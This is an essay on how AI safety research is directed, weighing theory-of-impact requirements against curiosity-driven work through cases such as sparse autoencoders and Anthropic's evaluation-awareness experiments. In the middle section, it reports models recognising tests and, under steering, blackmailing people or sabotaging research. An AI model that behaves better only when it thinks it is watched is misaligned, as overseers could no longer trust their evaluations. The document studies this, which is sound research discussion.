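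The team now thinks this was the wrong measure. A perfect copy would be very valuable, but nobody knew what a slightly better imperfect copy was worth. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says he doesn't think he "learned that much" in the first half of 2024. The team learned more once it asked what the tool could do. For example, it had predicted that a detector built from readable features would cope better with unfamiliar inputs. When Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this on prompts with harmful intent, sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are much simpler detectors applied directly to a model's activity. After this and other disappointments, the team cut back its basic work on the technique.

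Others reached similar conclusions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found several uses that looked promising, but simple alternatives did about as well. Two of the researchers belonged to or worked with Nanda's circle, so this evidence isn't wholly independent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) used artificial data with known true features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

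The team took this detour even though it had a theory of impact, which was that researchers could look for deception if they could read everything in a model's activity. Many reviewers in 2023 would have found this persuasive. Asking the team to defend the theory might have exposed the weak step from accurate copies to useful features, but it might equally have produced a better-written argument for the same work.

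An early practical test would have helped more. A funder could have asked which result within six months would make the team change course, and a comparison with linear probes was an obvious candidate. Schmidt Sciences comes close to this by asking applicants what they would learn from failure. An early test also suits exploratory work better than a full route to impact, because a researcher can name the test without knowing where the project will end.

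The work on sparse autoencoders wasn't wasted. Google DeepMind still rates them highly for finding things nobody thought to look for, and later researchers used them that way. Betley and colleagues describe one team that used them to find a "toxic persona" feature behind emergent misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) uses them to find features in four open models that could induce misalignment or almost remove it, and traces those features to web pages with stories about villains and domination. A funder who had stopped all work on the tool in mid-2024 would have saved money but probably delayed these findings.

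The team's judgement that it could have progressed much faster is also hard to check. It had to show that the method worked on large models before testing some of its uses, so part of those six months may have been necessary. The retrospective is also an argument for the team's new way of working, although few research groups would publish such an unflattering account of themselves.

### Exploring first and testing afterwards

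Jack Lindsey leads a small group at Anthropic that works in almost the opposite way. Lindsey (2026), in *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey*, says the group studies things like personality traits, emotional reactions and a model's ability to tell what is real. It also helps audit new models before release. According to Google DeepMind, the group starts with an interesting question or behaviour and tries whatever comes to mind until it understands what is happening. Lindsey values an objective test at the end but doesn't find one much help along the way.

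One project began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. After a month or two without a clear goal, the researchers found that a model's personas seemed to differ mainly in how closely they resemble the usual helpful assistant. That gave them something to test, such as whether keeping a model close to that assistant persona makes it harder to manipulate. Google DeepMind thinks the project might have made no progress if the researchers had tried to set such tests at the start.

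The group's best-known result concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% on some tests, but the model's output often included remarks that the situation looked like a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, couldn't rule out that this awareness partly explained the low rates of deception it had measured.

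The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that Anthropic then used a sparse autoencoder to compare an early version of the model with the final one, and found that features for fake or fictional content had become more active on the tests. The company also took the difference between the model's activity after the sentence "The following is a fictional scenario" and its activity after the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". The researchers collected fourteen such patterns and subtracted them one at a time while the model worked, a technique called steering.

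| Test | How often the model mentioned a test | Misaligned before steering | Misaligned after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations, such as a chance to delete evidence (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the pattern |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent at most |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The usual summary, a rise from 0% to about 8%, describes the strongest effect on one test. Most patterns produced rates between 1% and 5%, or zero. Choosing the largest of fourteen results exaggerates the effect a little, though ten random patterns produced no misaligned actions. Steering could also have impaired the model's reasoning, or removed something connected with ethics along with the awareness. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the invented temptations and over 40% of the sabotage prompts. Anthropic reasonably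 concludes that awareness explains part, but not all, of the new model's improvement.

The problem has grown since. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. Anthropic repeated the steering experiments on Claude Mythos Preview. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests much more often than earlier models, but that this had had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

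This project could have met even a strong demand for a theory of impact, because Anthropic needed to know whether its tests still worked and the people who would use the answer worked nearby. But the work began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The model then blackmailed people more often. In the same article, Google DeepMind presents the project both as a model of research that starts from a theory of change and as an example of following curiosity. A clear route to impact described after the work is done is therefore poor evidence that anyone followed it.

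A fixed target could have made the result worse. If Lindsey's group had promised only to stop the model from mentioning tests, it could have declared success with a pattern that had no effect on misaligned behaviour, because all fourteen patterns reduced such remarks. If it had promised to raise the misalignment rate, it would have had reason to pick patterns that made the model worse for unrelated reasons. The group had to keep exploring to learn which patterns were meaningful.

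Google DeepMind thinks few others should copy this freedom. The group can look inside new models before almost anyone else, so it is likely to find something interesting wherever it looks, and its members have shown unusually good judgement about what to pursue. A funder could reasonably ask less of researchers in that position. But doing so would have the same drawback as the Howard Hughes appointments, because a newcomer with a small open model has neither the access nor the track record.

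### How little four cases can prove

The two accidental discoveries are famous because they succeeded. Like most teams, Betley's had a backlog of failed experiments, and nobody has counted the odd questions that led nowhere. Betley also raises the possibility that other people have come very close to something important and missed it. Dead ends and near misses both go unreported, so these two cases have the same selection problem as the histories of penicillin and Teflon.

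The cases aren't independent either. Nanda explained grokking, led the work on sparse autoencoders, and leads the team that gives the most detailed available account of Lindsey's methods. If his view of what makes research productive is mistaken, three of the four cases may mislead in the same direction. The cases also weren't drawn at random, and even four random cases that all pointed the same way would be compatible with a true rate as low as 47%.

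None of the four involves an application that a funder rejected for lacking a theory of impact, so any claim about what such a demand would have stopped is a guess about how a reviewer would have behaved. Laboratories could gather better evidence with little effort by recording every side experiment, why someone tried it, how long it took and what came of it. After a year or two, they would know how often unplanned work in their field produces something useful, and how much of it they abandon before they can tell.

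## Whether a field without settled methods needs more direction or less

People who work on AI safety often call it pre-paradigmatic, a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn for a field whose members don't yet share methods, standards or model solutions. Defenders of impact statements think such a field needs more direction than others do, while critics think nobody in it knows enough to direct it.

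### Before a science has a theory

Those who want more direction and those who want less can both quote Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that until researchers agree on an achievement to build on, every fact that might bear on their subject seems about equally relevant, so they collect facts almost at random, mostly the ones that are easy to get. Before Newton, each writer on optics had to build the subject again from its foundations. Kuhn considered these writers scientists but thought their combined work was something less than science.

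In Kuhn's examples, researchers got direction from a theory, often a rough one, though a defender of impact requirements could argue that a practical goal would also give them a reason to prefer some facts to others. In the 1740s, people who thought of electricity as a fluid tried to collect it in a bottle, and they didn't need a plan for using it. The result was the Leyden jar, which stores electric charge, and Kuhn doubted that anyone exploring at random would have found it. Benjamin Franklin's success in explaining the jar then helped to unite the field behind his theory.

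Kuhn also thought that mature sciences advance quickly partly because scientists can leave urgent problems alone and choose ones they have the tools to solve, which engineers and many doctors can't do. Critics can cite this as a reason to let researchers choose their own problems. But Kuhn also saw that a community devoted to solvable puzzles can cut itself off from problems that matter to everyone else, such as curing cancer. People who fear dangerous AI think it poses a problem of that kind.

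In the 1970s three German scholars, Gernot Böhme, Wolfgang van den Daele and Wolfgang Krohn, built on Kuhn to ask when outside goals can guide the development of a science's theories. They called such guidance "finalization", from the Latin *finis*, meaning end or purpose. In their account, a science typically begins with an exploratory phase, before it has a theory. Researchers then develop a fundamental theory, and its unsolved problems determine what they work on next. Once the theory is mature, research can go in several directions, and economic or political goals can determine which ones researchers pursue. For example, after physicists had equations for the flow of fluids, the goal of flight could guide the theory of wings.

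On this account, it is too early for a funder to commission a theory of AI safety. But a field in its exploratory phase has no theoretical agenda for an outside goal to interrupt, and the goal can still determine which phenomena people study. Philosophers also objected that the three scholars hadn't shown any important theory to be complete in the sense their account required.

The recent history of AI doesn't fit the thesis well. Companies spent years pushing neural networks towards higher test scores and made very fast progress without a mature theory of why the networks work. So an outside goal can guide a field that has no theory, at least when people can measure how close they are to the goal, but there is no agreed measure of how safe a future AI system would be.

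In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* (2019), the philosopher Adrian Currie argued that a successful science of existential risk would have to be creative, and that present scientific incentives discourage creativity. That favours critics of impact requirements, but his broader idea is that a science is "well adapted" when its incentives suit what its members are in a position to know, so some parts of AI safety might need tight goals and others loose ones. Currie was also writing about scientific incentives in general, and his argument doesn't show that impact statements are among the harmful ones.

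### How Google DeepMind limits exploration

The most detailed case within AI safety for more direction comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which published its working rules in December 2025 after being disappointed by sparse autoencoders.

A focused project starts from a theory of change. The researchers pick an intermediate goal, which the team calls a North Star, such as detecting deception in future AI systems. They then choose a proxy task they can try on today's models, such as catching a model that lies about having faked its tests. A proxy task is good if success would convince the team that it had come closer to the goal. But it can still mislead them. For example, a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" would pass an easy test but miss a model that deceives strategically.

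The rules for exploratory projects are different. Researchers choose a setting where they are likely to find something useful, such as the workings of models that reason step by step, and follow their curiosity for a fixed time, which the team aims to keep to two weeks. Every few days they stop to ask what the big idea is, and at the end they look for an objective check on what they think they have found. A correct prediction about how a model will respond to some change is enough. If they find no check, they can extend the time once, and after that they should move on. In a talk that week, Nanda explained that most things a researcher could try are not fruitful, so researchers need something that helps them find out quickly when an idea isn't working.

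One project the team supervised illustrates the rules. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over a step. When the researchers supplied the word "Wait", the base model could backtrack fairly well too. They guessed that it had the ability but didn't use it at the right times. To check, they had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

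Venhoff and Arcuschin could hardly have described that check when they began, and the team's rules didn't require them to. For exploratory work, the team wants a promising setting beforehand and evidence afterwards, which is close to naming the problem on the scale of demands described at the start. A funder who cites the team to justify requiring a full route to impact from every applicant is asking for more than the team does.

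The team also claims that curiosity-driven work is over-represented relative to its value because many researchers find it most appealing. It gives no count, and elsewhere admits that it is hard to tell whether the most ambitious kind of interpretability is overcrowded. Its members disagree about how much priority curiosity should get. They accept that undirected work may produce the most important insights and that strict time limits may sacrifice some of them. They say that some fraction of the field would ideally explore freely, but not how large a fraction, so a funder could accept their whole argument and still protect a share of its budget for open research.

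### How soon to check

Whether two weeks is long enough depends on how quickly good ideas show promise. Suppose a researcher has 30 weeks to look for an idea worth pursuing, and 1 idea in 20 is good. She can give fifteen ideas two weeks each, or three ideas ten weeks each. Ten weeks always reveals a good idea, but two weeks may not. Ignoring false alarms, her chances of finding at least one good idea are:

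| Share of good ideas that show promise within two weeks | Two weeks each | Ten weeks each |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 46% | 14% |
| 20% | 14% | 14% |
| 10% | 7% | 14% |

A two-week limit lets her try five times as many ideas, so the short trials do better if more than about a fifth of good ideas show promise early. The limit can therefore be the better policy for her even if it misses most good ideas.

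But the ideas that a time limit misses are always the slow ones. If every researcher in a field uses the same limit, nobody will find those ideas, so the field may need some people who work without one, even if it suits most researchers. Google DeepMind accepts that some areas, such as the design of new kinds of network, need more time.

### Drifting towards easy problems

Defenders also hope that direction will stop researchers from choosing problems because they are easy. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, compares most AI safety researchers to the drunk in the old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

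Wentworth's main explanation is selection. Two new researchers, Alice and Bob, each spend a few months on a problem. Alice chooses a hard one, roughly how to get an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check. She correctly realises she is getting nowhere and moves to another area. Bob chooses an easier problem and gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Nobody can easily measure how much his work helps humanity survive, but anyone can see that he is making progress on something. If this happens across a whole field, most people end up working on easy problems, whether or not those are the right ones.

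A second mechanism is psychological. Carol glimpses the core of Alice's problem, doesn't see where to start, and turns back to something easier almost by reflex. She justifies this afterwards, for example by saying that the easier version will still make useful marginal progress. If someone argues her out of that justification, she finds another.

Wentworth assumes that most of the field has drifted, and acknowledges that many of the people concerned would disagree. The post offers an explanation for the drift but little evidence that it happened.

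If the explanation is right, requiring a route to impact is a poor remedy. Carol could easily complete an application form, because it asks for the kind of justification she already gives. Alice could name a more important problem than Bob's but no credible step towards solving it, so she would lose to him wherever reviewers score the route. Proxy tasks could make this worse, because the selection depends on visible progress. Wentworth instead proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist, who supposedly can see where to start on the hard problems, and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. This would direct people towards certain problems without asking them to forecast results.

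*AI #145* makes a similar complaint about mechanistic interpretability, arguing that it took too large a share of safety work because its progress was relatively easy to measure and to feel. A member of the DeepMind team found this a strange reason to resist the team's rules, since they exist to stop researchers from wrongly feeling that they are making progress. He added that a check has to be objective but doesn't have to be a number. Both sides think people were too easily satisfied, but they disagree about whether better tests would fix that or just give researchers something else that is easy to improve.

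*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 research agenda, excluded interpretability out of scepticism, according to a comment below the DeepMind post by someone who had worked on the agenda. The commenter called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". This slightly supports asking hard questions in advance. But people also doubt projects that go on to succeed, and nobody has measured how often such doubts turn out to be right.

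### What short timelines imply

Defenders can argue that time may be short, which few other young fields could claim. Google DeepMind's team wants its work to pay off within about ten years. It particularly values work that would pay off within two to five, in case artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, arrives that soon. The team also expects research on today's models to carry over best if AGI comes that early, because the first dangerous systems would probably resemble those models.

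Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that dangerous AI arrives and makes any later safety result useless. A two-year project then has a 64% chance of finishing in time, and a ten-year project has an 11% chance. The slow project's result would have to be about six times as valuable for the two projects to have the same expected value. If the yearly chance were 5%, it would have to be only about one and a half times as valuable. So two funders who agree about everything except timelines can reasonably choose different projects.

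However, this is an argument against slow research, and research without a route to impact isn't always slow. Nobody planned the discovery of emergent misalignment, yet other researchers were building on it within months. A project with a carefully planned route can still take ten years. A funder who worries about time could ask applicants when they expect to know whether the work is promising.

The DeepMind team says it would keep its approach even if AGI were 20 years away, because long-term progress generally consists of shorter steps and researchers take those steps faster when they get feedback. That is plausible, but it is a claim about research in general, and the Howard Hughes scientists did well under a funder that largely left them alone for years. One commenter instead concluded from short timelines that safety researchers should consider moving into activism and policy to gain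 more time.

### Breakthroughs that nobody planned

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, objected to this way of thinking in a comment below the DeepMind post. He expects that reasoning about theories of change and ten-year payoffs steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He wrote, in a version he called provocative, that it is "nearly impossible to identify a theory of change" in advance for the most important breakthroughs. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them.

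Neither Newton nor Darwin could have stated a route to impact. But they are famous because they succeeded, and much of the practical benefit of their work came long after they died. Someone who expects AGI in three years could therefore accept the comparison with them and still fund something else. They also knew what they were trying to explain, so they could have named their problem if a funder had required it.

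Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of the world's progress is incremental, so people who think incremental work can reduce the risk enough should generally prefer it. Ngo clarified that he doesn't think survival depends on understanding intelligence from first principles, and he puts the chance of catastrophe below 50%. But he is confident that work will do more good than harm only if it has a principled aim. The only areas of AI safety he considers robustly good are mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it is to have goals and make decisions. He is unsure whether much of the rest helps at all. Shah thinks it helps on average, though he would give any part of the field at least a 10% chance of making things worse.

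The disagreement is mostly about what AI safety needs, and only partly about whether anyone can plan a breakthrough. A funder can sensibly ask how each project would contribute if incremental improvements add up, but if the field needs a new understanding of intelligence, most of the routes that applicants can describe will lead to something less useful. Ngo doesn't want research without direction, either. He complains that large parts of the field no longer aim to solve the problem and instead work on evidence that might persuade politicians.

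In another discussion, Ngo says that funders struggle to tell in advance who will do good research, and to recognise good research even in hindsight. That is as much a reason to doubt reviewers' ability to judge whether work is principled as it is to doubt their scores for routes to impact.

Another commenter recalled a remark by Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. Collison found it hard to see how David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* would have scored well on the movement's measures. He compared the movement to a new metal detector that finds metals others miss, and thought the world needed several kinds of detector. On that view, a funder can keep requiring a route to impact as long as other funders don't copy it.

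### What Galileo was looking for

The computer scientist David Bau gave a fuller defence of curiosity at a workshop in December 2025. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) begins with the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, who by 1600 were grinding their fine glass into spectacles. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a telescope. Galileo heard of it and built a better one from Murano glass. Venice's senators doubled his salary after he showed them ships that were still fifty miles away. He then pointed the telescope at the sky and found the moons of Jupiter.

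Bau thinks AI offers a similar chance, because people now have, for the first time, a second example of rational thought, one they can take apart. A reader objected that Galileo hadn't been idly curious, since he had long worked on the great scientific questions of his day. Bau agreed, edited the post to say more about the dispute over whether the Earth moves, and wrote that "some questions are more important than others".

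With that correction, the story is mostly about a tool. Practical demand funded the lenses and the telescope, and Galileo used them on a question the people paying him hadn't asked. This is a good reason to let researchers use equipment and spare time for their own purposes, as OpenAI's team did by accident with grokking. It is less relevant to whether a funder should pay for a project with no question behind it. Galileo's gain was also in knowledge, which a charity that exists to reduce risk from AI might reasonably leave others to pursue.

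Bau also puts a practical benefit ahead of pure science. He thinks the most important interpretability research is the kind that helps people keep learning and understanding the world when machines can do much of their thinking. Most safety funders ask about a different benefit.

### Curiosity and dangerous progress

Some people worry that undirected research does harm. A commenter on the DeepMind post suggested that curiosity had mainly driven AI progress until commercial motives took over in recent years, and hesitated to encourage more curiosity, even among safety researchers. Ngo replied that AI researchers spent the field's first few decades trying to understand thinking, and that deep learning rose when they set this aside to improve scores that were easier to read. He admitted that it is easy to make a theory fit the past. If he is right, measurable targets sped up AI more than curiosity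 did, which should worry people who want more proxy tasks.

Requiring a route to impact does little about the danger of side effects, because applicants respond by describing benefits. For example, a method that makes models follow instructions more reliably has an obvious safety purpose, but it also makes a better product. A funder worried about such side effects has to include separate questions about them, as on the X-Risk Sheet, for both practical and exploratory projects.

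Defenders also suspect that some researchers use the safety label for work they would have done anyway. Asking about impact may catch those who haven't thought of an answer. But applicants can also infer from the question what kind of answer to give, and British academics wrote impact statements they didn't believe without much difficulty. Reviewers would probably learn more from a test that a relabelled project is likely to fail however well its proposal is written, such as whether the method beats a simple alternative at some task that matters for safety. Applicants can describe such a test in advance.

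### A distant goal with nearby tests

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work, which DeepMind's team gave up. Leo Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI and was giving his personal opinion. He argues that understanding saves work. A programmer who can look inside a running program immediately notices that many assumptions were wrong, whereas one who sees only scraps of output needs many experiments and may still be misled. Gao also expects AGI to look very different from today's models, and argues that researchers must know why a safety method works to tell when it is about to stop working.

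Gao believes open-ended exploration is disproportionately good at producing breakthroughs, but gives no evidence for this. He still wants researchers to test their circuits, so he isn't asking funders to take progress on trust. A circuit is a small part of a network that supposedly produces some behaviour, and one test is whether the behaviour survives when researchers replace everything outside the circuit with average values.

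He also measures progress by how small a circuit can explain a behaviour. A well-known circuit from 2022 included more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500. Gao and his colleagues now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is less impressive than it looks because they trained new models that are easier to read, though he thinks they could extend the technique to existing models. Every current technique still scores zero on the strictest tests he can devise.

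Gao can therefore measure progress, but he can't defend a route to impact step by step. He can show that circuits are getting simpler, but he can't say when this will lead to full understanding, and he concedes that it might never do so. DeepMind's team would ask what the simpler circuits allow anyone to do. Its months of work on sparse autoencoders are a good reason to ask, because the numbers kept improving there too.

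One commenter on Gao's post thought the goal was unattainable, because answering even one question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model undermines the answer. Yet this commenter liked most of the projects Gao described, wanted them in the field's portfolio, and suspected that the two agreed about what to do in practice. Another commenter thought an agenda should count as "promising" if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

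*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* doubts that funders can have both kinds of work. Looking inside a model takes extra effort, so when reviewers compare it with methods that ignore the inside, only the projects that outperform those methods survive, whether or not they produced any understanding. DeepMind's team does want to judge ambitious projects by their results on tasks, but it accepts tasks as modest as correctly predicting what a model will do. A project that had produced understanding should be able to make such a prediction. How much understanding is lost depends on whether reviewers accept these predictions or insist that projects beat the simpler method.

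### Choosing problems without demanding routes

Direction can mean that a funder decides which problems deserve more money and people, or that every project must explain how it will lead to a benefit. People on both sides of this debate mostly want the first kind. Wentworth wants more work on the hard core of alignment, Ngo on the nature of intelligence, and Gao on the inner workings of networks, but none of them could defend every step from that work to safer AI.

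The DeepMind team's own experience also supports this. When it searched records of Gemini 3 Pro's training for anything odd, it found the work much less productive until it had a goal in mind. Its goals were tentative and short, such as discovering strange behaviour in future models so that developers can fix it, which an applicant could write in one line. The team recommends combining a provisional goal with free exploration, especially for less experienced researchers, who are also the most likely to be applying for their first grant.

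Asking for a more detailed route to impact makes more sense when the method is known and the main uncertainty is whether anyone will use the result. For example, a team that wants to build a monitor for AI agents should know who would run it and what they would do when it raised an alarm.

A large funder that picks the wrong problem can misdirect dozens of people for years, whereas reviewers who misjudge one project's route lose the field only that project. A list of approved problems also shuts out researchers whose question isn't on it, and no one would have listed the clock arithmetic that led to grokking. The usual protection is to have several funders who choose differently, as the leaders of Project Hindsight recommended for weapons research. AI safety has few large funders, so it has less of this protection than medicine does.

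### When AI agents run the experiments

AI agents have started to take over experimental work in this field. Google DeepMind's team says one of interpretability's successes is that researchers have made some investigations systematic enough for agents to carry out.

Asking for forecasts is less useful when experiments are quick. If agents let the researcher with 30 weeks finish a ten-week trial in two, she can give fifteen ideas a full trial. Her chance of finding a good one rises from 14% to 54%, however slowly good ideas used to show promise. When a trial takes less time than an application, a funder may do better to pay for the trial and look at the result. This follows Arrow's advice to start many projects and drop most of them, but with much less time spent on each.

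However, agents need a way to tell which trials succeeded, so they will probably help most with failures that people have already described and know how to measure. That makes problems with a good proxy task more rewarding to work on, and could draw even more of the field to the easy problems under Wentworth's streetlight. Somebody still has to notice a failure before an agent can work on it. Emergent misalignment became a measurable problem only after Betley asked an odd question of a model that was supposed to be writing code. If agents take over the measurable work, human researchers may be most useful on questions that nobody yet knows how to score, which is an argument for funding more exploration by people.

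*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) offers a possible way to avoid choosing between the two. It proposes training an AI assistant on a measurable task that it can do well only by learning how another model works inside, such as predicting that model's behaviour from its internal activity. In one version, the assistant must pass what it learns through a short list of concepts that a person can read. The assistant would pursue something like Gao's full understanding, while people judged it by answers they could often check, as DeepMind's team wants. The assistant could still end up understanding the model far better than the people who read its list.

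When experiments are easy to run, someone still has to decide which results deserve attention. In the TASTE study, even the best AI model was much worse than human researchers at judging which proposals experts would prefer. If AI agents produce a hundred unusual findings a week, a laboratory may not have enough people who can tell which ones matter. A written route to impact could then be more useful for a finding than for a proposal.

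AI agents also give researchers with slow projects a new answer to the argument about time. A researcher with a ten-year plan can say that AI will do most of the work in two years. That may well be true, but every applicant with a slow project can say it, so it doesn't help a funder choose among them.
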